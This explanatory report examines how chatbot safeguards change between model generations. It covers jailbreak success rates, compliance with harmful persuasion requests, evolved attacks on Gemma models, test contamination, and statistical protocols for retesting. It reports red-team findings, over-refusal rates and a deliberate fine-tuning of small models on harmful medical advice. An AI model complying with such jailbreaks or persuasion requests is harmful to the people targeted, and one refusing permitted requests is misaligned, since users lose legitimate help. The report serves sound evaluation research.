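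The table shows the attack success rate for each model and its successor.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

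These figures come from the article's appendix. The main text gives different ones for the older models, including 6.7% with images and 4.3% without for GPT-4o. The appendix is more credible because its figures fit the changes Ford and colleagues report: rises of 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and falls of 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. With the main text's figures, GPT's rise would be about 21 points.

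GPT's rise came entirely from prompts with images. On text alone, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o, so a text-only test would have shown an improvement. OpenAI's results are compatible with this. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as GPT-4o on StrongReject, a published test of known jailbreaks.

Seventeen raters scored the older models and 12 scored the newer ones, and the two panels probably shared few or no members. In the researchers' statistical model, raters' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.60. Two separate panels would therefore add an uncertainty of about 0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23 to any comparison between generations. The published uncertainty for these comparisons is 0.23–0.24, compared with 0.06–0.07 for comparisons among the older models.

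A stricter second panel would have tended to raise the rates for all four families, so the change of raters doesn't explain why two rose and two fell, though it could have made any of the changes look larger or smaller. In the statistical model that adjusts for raters, GPT and Claude still get clearly worse with images, but Claude's change on text is small enough to be uncertain. These estimates are provisional because the calculation did not fully converge.

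The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. OpenAI had by then begun training models to give safe partial answers, and raters can find more to object to in an answer than in a refusal. It is unclear how much of the rise the drop in refusals explains, because the refusal figures are also inconsistent. Ford and colleagues write that Claude refused most often in both rounds, but their appendix estimates that GPT-4o refused about 83% of prompts with images and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 3%.

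### Do model families keep their habits?

Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about how much safety behaviour changes between generations. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found large changes in four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave three generations of each family five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per test. Every model answered each question under three sets of instructions.

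With four families, five tests and two steps between generations, there were 40 changes to measure. Fan and colleagues took the size of each change, ignored its direction and calculated the average:

average drift = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₄₀|) / 40

where each d is the newer model's score minus the older one's, in percentage points. The result was 8.0 points. Scores went down in 19 of the 40 steps.

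Chance alone would make this average greater than zero, because rises and falls can't cancel out. Fan and colleagues therefore simulated results in which all three generations had the same probability of answering correctly. The average drift in these simulations was 2.2 points, and it exceeded 3.3 in only one in a thousand. The simulations treated the three sets of instructions as independent, although all three used the same questions. If the second and third sets had added no information, the average drift expected by chance would be √3 times as large, or about 3.8 points, which is still less than half of the observed drift.

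The scores clearly changed, but they are weak evidence of what the models would refuse. Only two of the five tests concerned safety, and their scores changed less than the others, by an average of about 6.4 points. In those two tests, Fan and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about refusal and compared the answer with a label assigned by a simple rule. The first Yi model scored 47% on one of them, where guessing would give 50%. Its successors' scores rose to 70%, but this may be largely because they understood the question better.

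In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used an AI judge to classify open models' written responses to requests from XSTest and three other public collections as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They concluded that refusal and compliance varied less within a model family than between families. For example, Llama models tended to refuse harmless requests more often, while Qwen models refused few.

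Both audits included the same three generations of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: correct yes-or-no answers, XSTest | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Fan and colleagues: correct yes-or-no answers, ToxiGen | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: over-refusal, XSTest | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
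| Al Hasan and Biswas: over-refusal, ToxiGen | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: unsafe compliance, OR-Bench | 4.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

By the first measure, Qwen got about 10 points worse on both collections, but in its actual replies, over-refusal stayed low and unsafe compliance on OR-Bench almost disappeared. The audits measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, since a model can get worse at answering questions about refusal without changing what it refuses.

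But "stable" is too strong a word for the second audit's results. Qwen's unsafe compliance on OR-Bench fell by more than 90% in one generation. Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama's over-refusal on ToxiGen as rising from 6.6% to 8.6%, but this leaves out the generation in between, which reached 17.1%. They statistically compared results within and between families only for Llama and Qwen, and found no significant difference. A family's history is a reasonable guide to whether its next model will be cautious or permissive, but it can't replace a new test.

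### Persuasion requests, six months later

In most safeguard tests, testers ask a model for help with something harmful. In August 2025, FAR.AI published a test in which they instead ask it to persuade someone of a view, on topics that range from harmless preferences to recruitment for terrorism. The test counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they would convince anyone. Leading models at the time refused nearly all direct requests for help with crimes, but many would try to persuade other people to commit them. On the clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious of four prominent models tried in about a quarter of cases.

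*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of these requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and the other adding urgency, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%, so that wording doesn't account for the high rate.

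However, the 90% applies only when Gemini 3 Pro runs at its low reasoning setting, which limits how much it thinks before answering. At the high setting, the rate was about 25%, somewhat better than the older model's 35%. The setting made no difference for the newer GPT and Claude models.

The answer also depends on which versions a tester compares. Google released several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro during 2025, and the rate at which they attempted harmful persuasion rose and fell sharply with no overall trend. A tester who compared only two of them could have reported progress or decline that the versions in between did not support. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model in the newer generation, attempted harmful persuasion much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous series the Flash models had been less safe than the Pro models.

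GPT and Claude also improved less broadly than the near-zero figures suggest. When Kowal and colleagues asked for persuasion about conspiracy theories or undermining human control over AI, the two models refused only 15–20% of the time, up from about zero. A test limited to those topics would have found that both models still complied in most cases.

### Why an old prompt set can make a new model look safer

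Attacks that worked on one model may fail on the next even if the new model is just as easy to attack in other ways. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used software to evolve attacks separately against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Attacks developed for one generation succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time on the others.

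Attacks developed for other generations succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4. A tester who relied on them would have put Gemma 4's failure rate at less than a quarter of what a fresh search found. A likely explanation is that Mitra's software exploits weaknesses specific to the model it is attacking. Google is unlikely to have trained Gemma 4 on these attacks, because the software had only just produced them.

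Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and the results for Gemma 2 varied widely. A second AI judge confirmed only 74% of the responses that the first had labelled harmful. The ranking of the three generations is therefore provisional. But even if a quarter of the fresh attacks counted as successful against Gemma 4 were scoring errors, fresh attacks would still have succeeded much more often than old ones.

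A prompt set can also miss a weakness because it covers the wrong subjects. Attacks about cybercrime succeeded 47–83% of the time on the first three Gemma generations but only 2% on Gemma 4. Attacks about misinformation succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2, 80% on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4. A test limited to cybercrime would have shown a large improvement between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 and missed that misinformation attacks succeeded about three times as often.

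An overall score can hide this kind of change even when the test covers the right subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models were deliberately altered by training them on varying amounts of subtly harmful medical advice. The training mainly affected particular kinds of behaviour, and a single score across all the questions would have missed the effects.

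### Have developers trained on the prompts?

A score can also rise because the developer trained on the test's own prompts, which researchers call contamination. Developers have the opportunity to do this because AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongReject are public, and FAR.AI released the code for its persuasion test about six months before the retest. GPT and Claude improved in that time. The improvement could have come from OpenAI and Anthropic using that code, or equally from broader training against radicalisation and abuse.

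A recent private test provides clearer evidence that developers respond to specific results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship model with its biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although a comparable version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had refused them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model less than three weeks after receiving the preliminary findings.

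This is a good outcome for safety, and one of the main reasons to test before release. But the second result is weaker evidence than it would have been on a first test, because OpenAI already knew what kind of request had failed. The versions with all filters on had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed both the decline and the fix.

Other results suggest that publishing a test doesn't automatically raise scores on it. Google had the same access to FAR.AI's code as its competitors, yet Gemini 3 Pro did very badly at the low reasoning setting. Fan and colleagues point out that widespread training on test questions should have raised scores, but scores fell in nearly half of the steps they measured. This is only weak evidence against such training, because they changed the format of most of the tests and did not check whether the models had seen the questions.

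None of these studies compared published prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, which would be the most direct way to check whether a model has learned the general rule or just the published examples. Without that comparison, a bad score on a public prompt set is more informative than a good one, because it shows a weakness that remains even though the developer could have prepared for the test.

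### When the developer replaces the test

Companies can compare generations of models more easily than outsiders can, because they keep their old models and private prompts. But they also replace tests that have become too easy. In its 2025 report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of forbidden content. The test was no longer useful for detecting small changes, and the company planned to stop publishing the results. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the old test alongside a harder one, made up mostly of multi-turn conversations, and warned readers to expect lower scores on the new test.

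OpenAI built the harder test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Selecting cases this way can also favour later models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, and the tester keeps the 100 on which it failed. If the same model is given those 100 again, it will fail on only about ten. A successor with identical safeguards would also fail on about ten, and its developer could mistake this for a 90% reduction in failures. Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts removes this effect, though the prompts may still target weaknesses peculiar to that model.

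OpenAI also changed its jailbreak test when it evaluated GPT-5.2, removing the StrongReject examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers quickly, scored 0.878 on the remaining examples, compared with 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The failure rate therefore rose fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%.

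Removing easy examples raises every model's failure rate but doesn't change the ratio between the rates. If OpenAI had removed half of the examples, the same failures would have been 1.2% and 6.1% of the original set. The company traced some of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures to grading errors, but it also found a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering did better than its predecessor on the same test.

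OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red teamers. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so it had not simply become more cautious. These results are better evidence of progress than a high score on an old public list, although OpenAI both chose the requests and graded the responses.

The older model in a comparison may have been updated since its launch. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that the figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it first published. A table can therefore compare the new model fairly with the latest version of its predecessor but understate or overstate how much has changed since the predecessor's launch.

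Anthropic's results show how a change in the test can look like a trend. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Harmful responses had therefore risen from about 0.8% to 2.2%. But Anthropic had also added a category on illegal drugs, split self-harm and eating disorders into separate tests, and merged two categories on child sexual abuse. If the Opus 4.6 score came from the earlier version of the test, the new drug requests might explain part of the difference.

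The lower API scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from a later report, so they may not continue the decline. Anthropic also describes Opus 5 as performing comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which doesn't fit a steady decline. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5's results comparable to the previous model's, but it had updated its longer test conversations about tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats.

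Sometimes the developer changes what it wants the model to refuse. Fable 5's safeguards blocked requests to find security weaknesses in source code, but Anthropic decided to allow them in Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. These requests are useful to people defending their own software. A prompt set from the time of Fable 5 might still list them as harmful, and the newer models would then fail for doing what Anthropic intended.

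## How should a safeguard test be designed, reported and repeated?

A tester who plans to repeat a safeguard test has to make most of the important decisions before sending the first prompt, because the company may withdraw that version of the chatbot before the retest. After that, nobody can collect a missing baseline or find out which settings were on.

### A protocol in eight steps

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a consumer chatbot writes health disinformation on request, and whether this changes over time.

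1. State the claim. A test can contradict "the free web version complies with fewer than 10% of direct requests for health disinformation", but not "the chatbot is safe". The tester should also decide how large a change would matter, because that determines how many prompts she needs.
2. Write each request in several wordings, since one wording misses many failures. Choose the jailbreak techniques separately, and report their results apart from those for direct prompts. If the claim concerns determined attackers, let some testers adapt their approach as they go.
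3. Send each prompt several times, always in a new conversation, and fix the number of attempts in advance. Report the average over all replies as well as the at-least-once rate.
4. Include harmless controls on the same subjects, such as a request for an accurate article about sunscreen. If unsafe compliance falls while refusals of the controls rise, the chatbot may just be avoiding the subject.
5. Save the full text of every reply, including error messages, so that a later judge can score it again.
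6. Record the model version, access route, settings and date.
7. Fix the judge and its written instructions, and have people check a sample of its verdicts at each date.
8. Set a date for the retest, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model, an announced change to a filter or a newly published jailbreak technique. The date matters because companies don't announce every change. With a test every 12 weeks, an unannounced change would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average.

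Testers often neglect a model's settings, but one setting can determine whether a test finds harmful answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, which was the default, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions, compared with 42% when reasoning was switched off.

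A model's name may also not identify the exact version tested. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name, which OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Where a company offers dated versions, the tester should use one and record its full name.

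### How many prompts does a retest need?

Suppose the tester wants to notice if unsafe compliance rises from 5% to 15%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If she uses different prompts at each date, the number she needs each time is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

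where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137, and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives 141. She therefore needs about 140 prompts at each date. With only 35, she would detect the rise less than a third of the time.

Even with 140 prompts, she would miss a real rise of this size one time in five. A tester who considers a missed failure worse than a false alarm could aim for 90% power, which takes about 184 prompts. Detecting small changes in rare failures takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

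All these figures assume independent prompts. Repeats of one prompt provide less information than independent prompts, and so do paraphrases of one request, which also tend to succeed or fail together. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. With three times the variance, a tester would need about 420 paraphrased prompts to match 140 independent ones.

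Sending the same prompts at both dates can reduce the number, because the tester can compare each prompt with itself. A prompt that fails both times, or neither time, gives no sign of a change in either direction. Let b be the share of prompts that went from safe to unsafe and c the share that went from unsafe to safe. The rise in the failure rate is then b − c, and the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

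All three rows of the table describe a rise from 5% to 15%.

| How the prompts behave | Safe to unsafe (b) | Unsafe to safe (c) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March result says nothing about June | 14.25% | 4.25% | 137 |
| Some of the same prompts fail both times | 12% | 2% | 102 |
| Every prompt that failed in March fails again | 10% | 0% | 71 |

Pairing saves the most prompts when some nearly always fail and others almost never do, and it saves none when every prompt has the same chance of failing. The tester can't know b and c beforehand, so it is safer to plan for 140 prompts and treat any benefit from pairing as extra statistical power.

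Repeating a test with the same prompts lets testers count how many answers switch in each direction. Suppose a chatbot answers 7 of 140 prompts unsafely in March and 21 in June, with 17 switching from safe to unsafe and three the other way. If the chatbot had not changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would then happen only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

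### The null test

Before attributing a difference to the chatbot, a tester should measure how large a difference her own procedure can produce by chance. Kaplan did this with a null test. Each model answered every question twice under the same conditions, and he compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Any difference he measured was noise, because the true difference was zero.

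Across 40 model configurations, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about whether the model would seek power or resources for itself. A 95% interval for the difference should wrongly exclude zero in about 2 of 40 comparisons. It did so in 2 on these questions and in none on harmful requests, so the error bars were about the right width.

Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2–16% from the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a steadier judge. But a null test can't detect a mistake the judge makes every time, because it affects both samples equally.

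A test may find no problems only because it can't detect them, so Kaplan also tried his test on the models he had trained on harmful advice. Someone testing a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, but could run the same prompts on a model known to have weak safeguards and check that the results differ.

Two samples taken one after the other also miss some of the noise in a real retest. The scores of Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A tester should therefore repeat the null test a few days apart, on a dated version of the model if possible, before relying on a small difference between March and June.

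When a retest finds no change, the report should state the largest change the retest could have missed. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan's method could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11–23 points, depending on the comparison. A safeguard could therefore become much weaker without such a test finding a significant change.

### Spending repeats where they tell the most

Sending every prompt equally often wastes effort on prompts whose behaviour is already clear. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, propose choosing each prompt in light of the replies so far. The tester starts with a range of plausible refusal rates for every prompt and updates it after each reply. If she begins by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after r refusals in n attempts her estimate is

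refusal rate ~ Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r)

where Beta is a standard probability curve for an unknown proportion. It narrows as the attempts accumulate.

Suppose a tester wants to count the prompts that a chatbot refuses more than 80% of the time. After ten attempts at each of three prompts, the chatbot has refused prompt A ten times, prompt B eight times and prompt C twice. The chance that the true refusal rate is above 80% is about 91% for A, 38% for B and almost zero for C. Another reply to B should reduce the uncertainty in the count the most, so the tester sends B next, updates the estimate and chooses again.

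Kher and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini with 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They counted the prompts whose refusal rate was above a set threshold. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer replies than sending every prompt equally often. At 95%, it saved nothing, because almost every prompt needed many attempts. The chatbot refused most prompts nearly every time, but it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 95%, compared with 13 for a rate above 80%.

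An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts beforehand. If she keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look striking, she will get too many false alarms. The Bayesian estimates remain valid when earlier replies determine which prompt to send next. But the method only gives more precise results for the prompts on the list.

To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues send every prompt they select to both systems. In a simulation with a very small budget, this identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% when every prompt was repeated equally often. Both systems must be available at once, so the method suits a company comparing an update with its current version better than an outsider retesting months later.

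### Counting the outcomes that changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a very simple measure of drift between two versions:

drift = prompts whose outcome changed / all prompts

An outcome here is a category, such as answering or refusing. In the example with 140 prompts, 20 outcomes changed, so the drift is 14%. It would also be 14% if ten prompts had become unsafe and ten safe, although the failure rate would not have changed.

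Chance can produce the same figure. If 40 of the 140 prompts were borderline, with a 50% chance of failing each time, about 20 outcomes would change between two tests of an unchanged chatbot. The tester should therefore compare the drift with the figure from a null test. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not detect changes within a category. A chatbot that used to give vague harmful advice and now gives precise instructions would show no drift.

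The measure is still useful for finding replies that someone should read. Reporting how many prompts became unsafe and how many became safe adds one line and removes the worst ambiguity.

Businesses that build products on another company's model can use such comparisons to decide whether to adopt an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends that these businesses write down what the model must do and group their tests by type of risk. It also recommends blocking any update that falls below the required score in any group, so that an improvement in one group doesn't hide a failure in another.

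Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial using 25 coding prompts rather than harmful requests, with three to five runs per prompt. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

They also leave open how to choose the required scores. A rule of "no unsafe replies" would often reject an update that is no worse than the current version. If both versions fail 1% of the time, the update will break the rule in about three out of four tests of 140 independent prompts. A business could instead block only updates that are clearly worse than the version it already uses, but this works only while the old version remains available. If the provider changes the model without notice, the business can only discover the problem afterwards and switch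 to another model or add its own filter.

### What governments and regulators ask for

The EU has the strongest official expectations about retesting. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties to address large-scale risks from the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that its AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

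The details about retesting are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign. If a company signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the code. Following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties, and companies that don't sign still have those duties.

Signatories agree to reassess a model when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change, such as further training or access to new tools, they must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. They also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Between full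 assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, such as certain dates or stages of development.

The tests have to cover jailbreaking wherever the company relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable. Companies must also consider how likely those safeguards are to weaken. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the code's overall standard of risk management to be far above current industry practice.

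The code would not necessarily catch a change like Copilot's in 2023. It concentrates on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, so it may not cover a chatbot that writes false blog posts about sunscreen. A change must also be "material", and the company is the first to judge whether it is. The code does not require a company to send the same prompts again, and the company can reuse earlier results that it considers still appropriate.

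Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of prompts and replies from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five samples are enough to show what the replies looked like, but too few to score the test again.

The UK guidance is advice from AISI, which offers developers recommended practices and a template of questions for evaluating safeguards. AISI also says it runs its own tests after significant post-release changes, such as a major update or a new tool, and after outside developments, such as the discovery of a new way round safeguards. Testing after outside developments is valuable because a safeguard can become easier to defeat even if the company has changed nothing.

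In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published draft practices for voluntary use, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on them until 31 March 2026. In a separate publication, NIST uses results from 22 models to show how better statistical methods can measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reports that NIST later sought comments on a framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. None of these documents requires retesting.

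### Where testers still disagree

Some testers prefer to report the average failure rate, and others the worst case. The average needs few repeats and describes the risk from a typical request on the list, but attackers look for the request that works. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that GPT-4o-mini refused at least one of the 100 harmful prompts less than 2% of the time, even though it almost always refused most of them. Abbas and colleagues add that an average can hide a much higher failure rate for one group of users, and argue that safety limits should hold for each affected group separately.

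A worst-case result can depend on a single prompt, however, and that prompt may not be harmful, or the judge may have misread the replies. Counting the prompts on which the safeguard fails more often than a stated limit is a good compromise, because it shows whether weaknesses are widespread without letting one doubtful prompt decide the result. Reports should give the average alongside this count because the average is easier to track over time.

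Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update with both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. Only fixed prompts allow a paired comparison between versions, but developers can train on them, and they may become too easy. Testers should also run the fresh prompts on the old version while it is still available. Otherwise, they won't know whether a different score comes from the chatbot or the prompts.

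Publishing the prompts lets outsiders repeat the test and check whether the prompts are really harmful, but it also makes it easier for a developer to prepare. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that withholds its test data for this reason, although the programme initially covers models that interpret images, not safeguards.

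A tester cannot keep her prompts completely secret, because the company receives them whenever she sends them to its servers. Signatories of the European Commission's code promise not to train on independent evaluators' prompts or the replies without permission. For ordinary harmful requests, testers could publish the method and a random sample of prompts, and release the rest once they stop using them. They should not publish working jailbreaks that would give attackers dangerous help.

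There is also no agreement on who should pay for testing. Developers profit from the product, decide when to change it and can test it most cheaply, but they have an interest in a good result. Public funding would give testers more independence, but taxpayers would be paying to check a private company's product. Businesses that use a model know which failures would hurt their customers, but each would have to pay for much the same tests. Chishti and colleagues also warn that continuous testing would add to these businesses' costs and slow their releases.

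Under the European Commission's code, developers already have to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But free access doesn't cover the work of writing the prompts and checking the judge. The fairest arrangement would be for developers to pay for this work too, through a fund they don't control, with retests scheduled in advance so that testers can't lose their next contract over a bad result.
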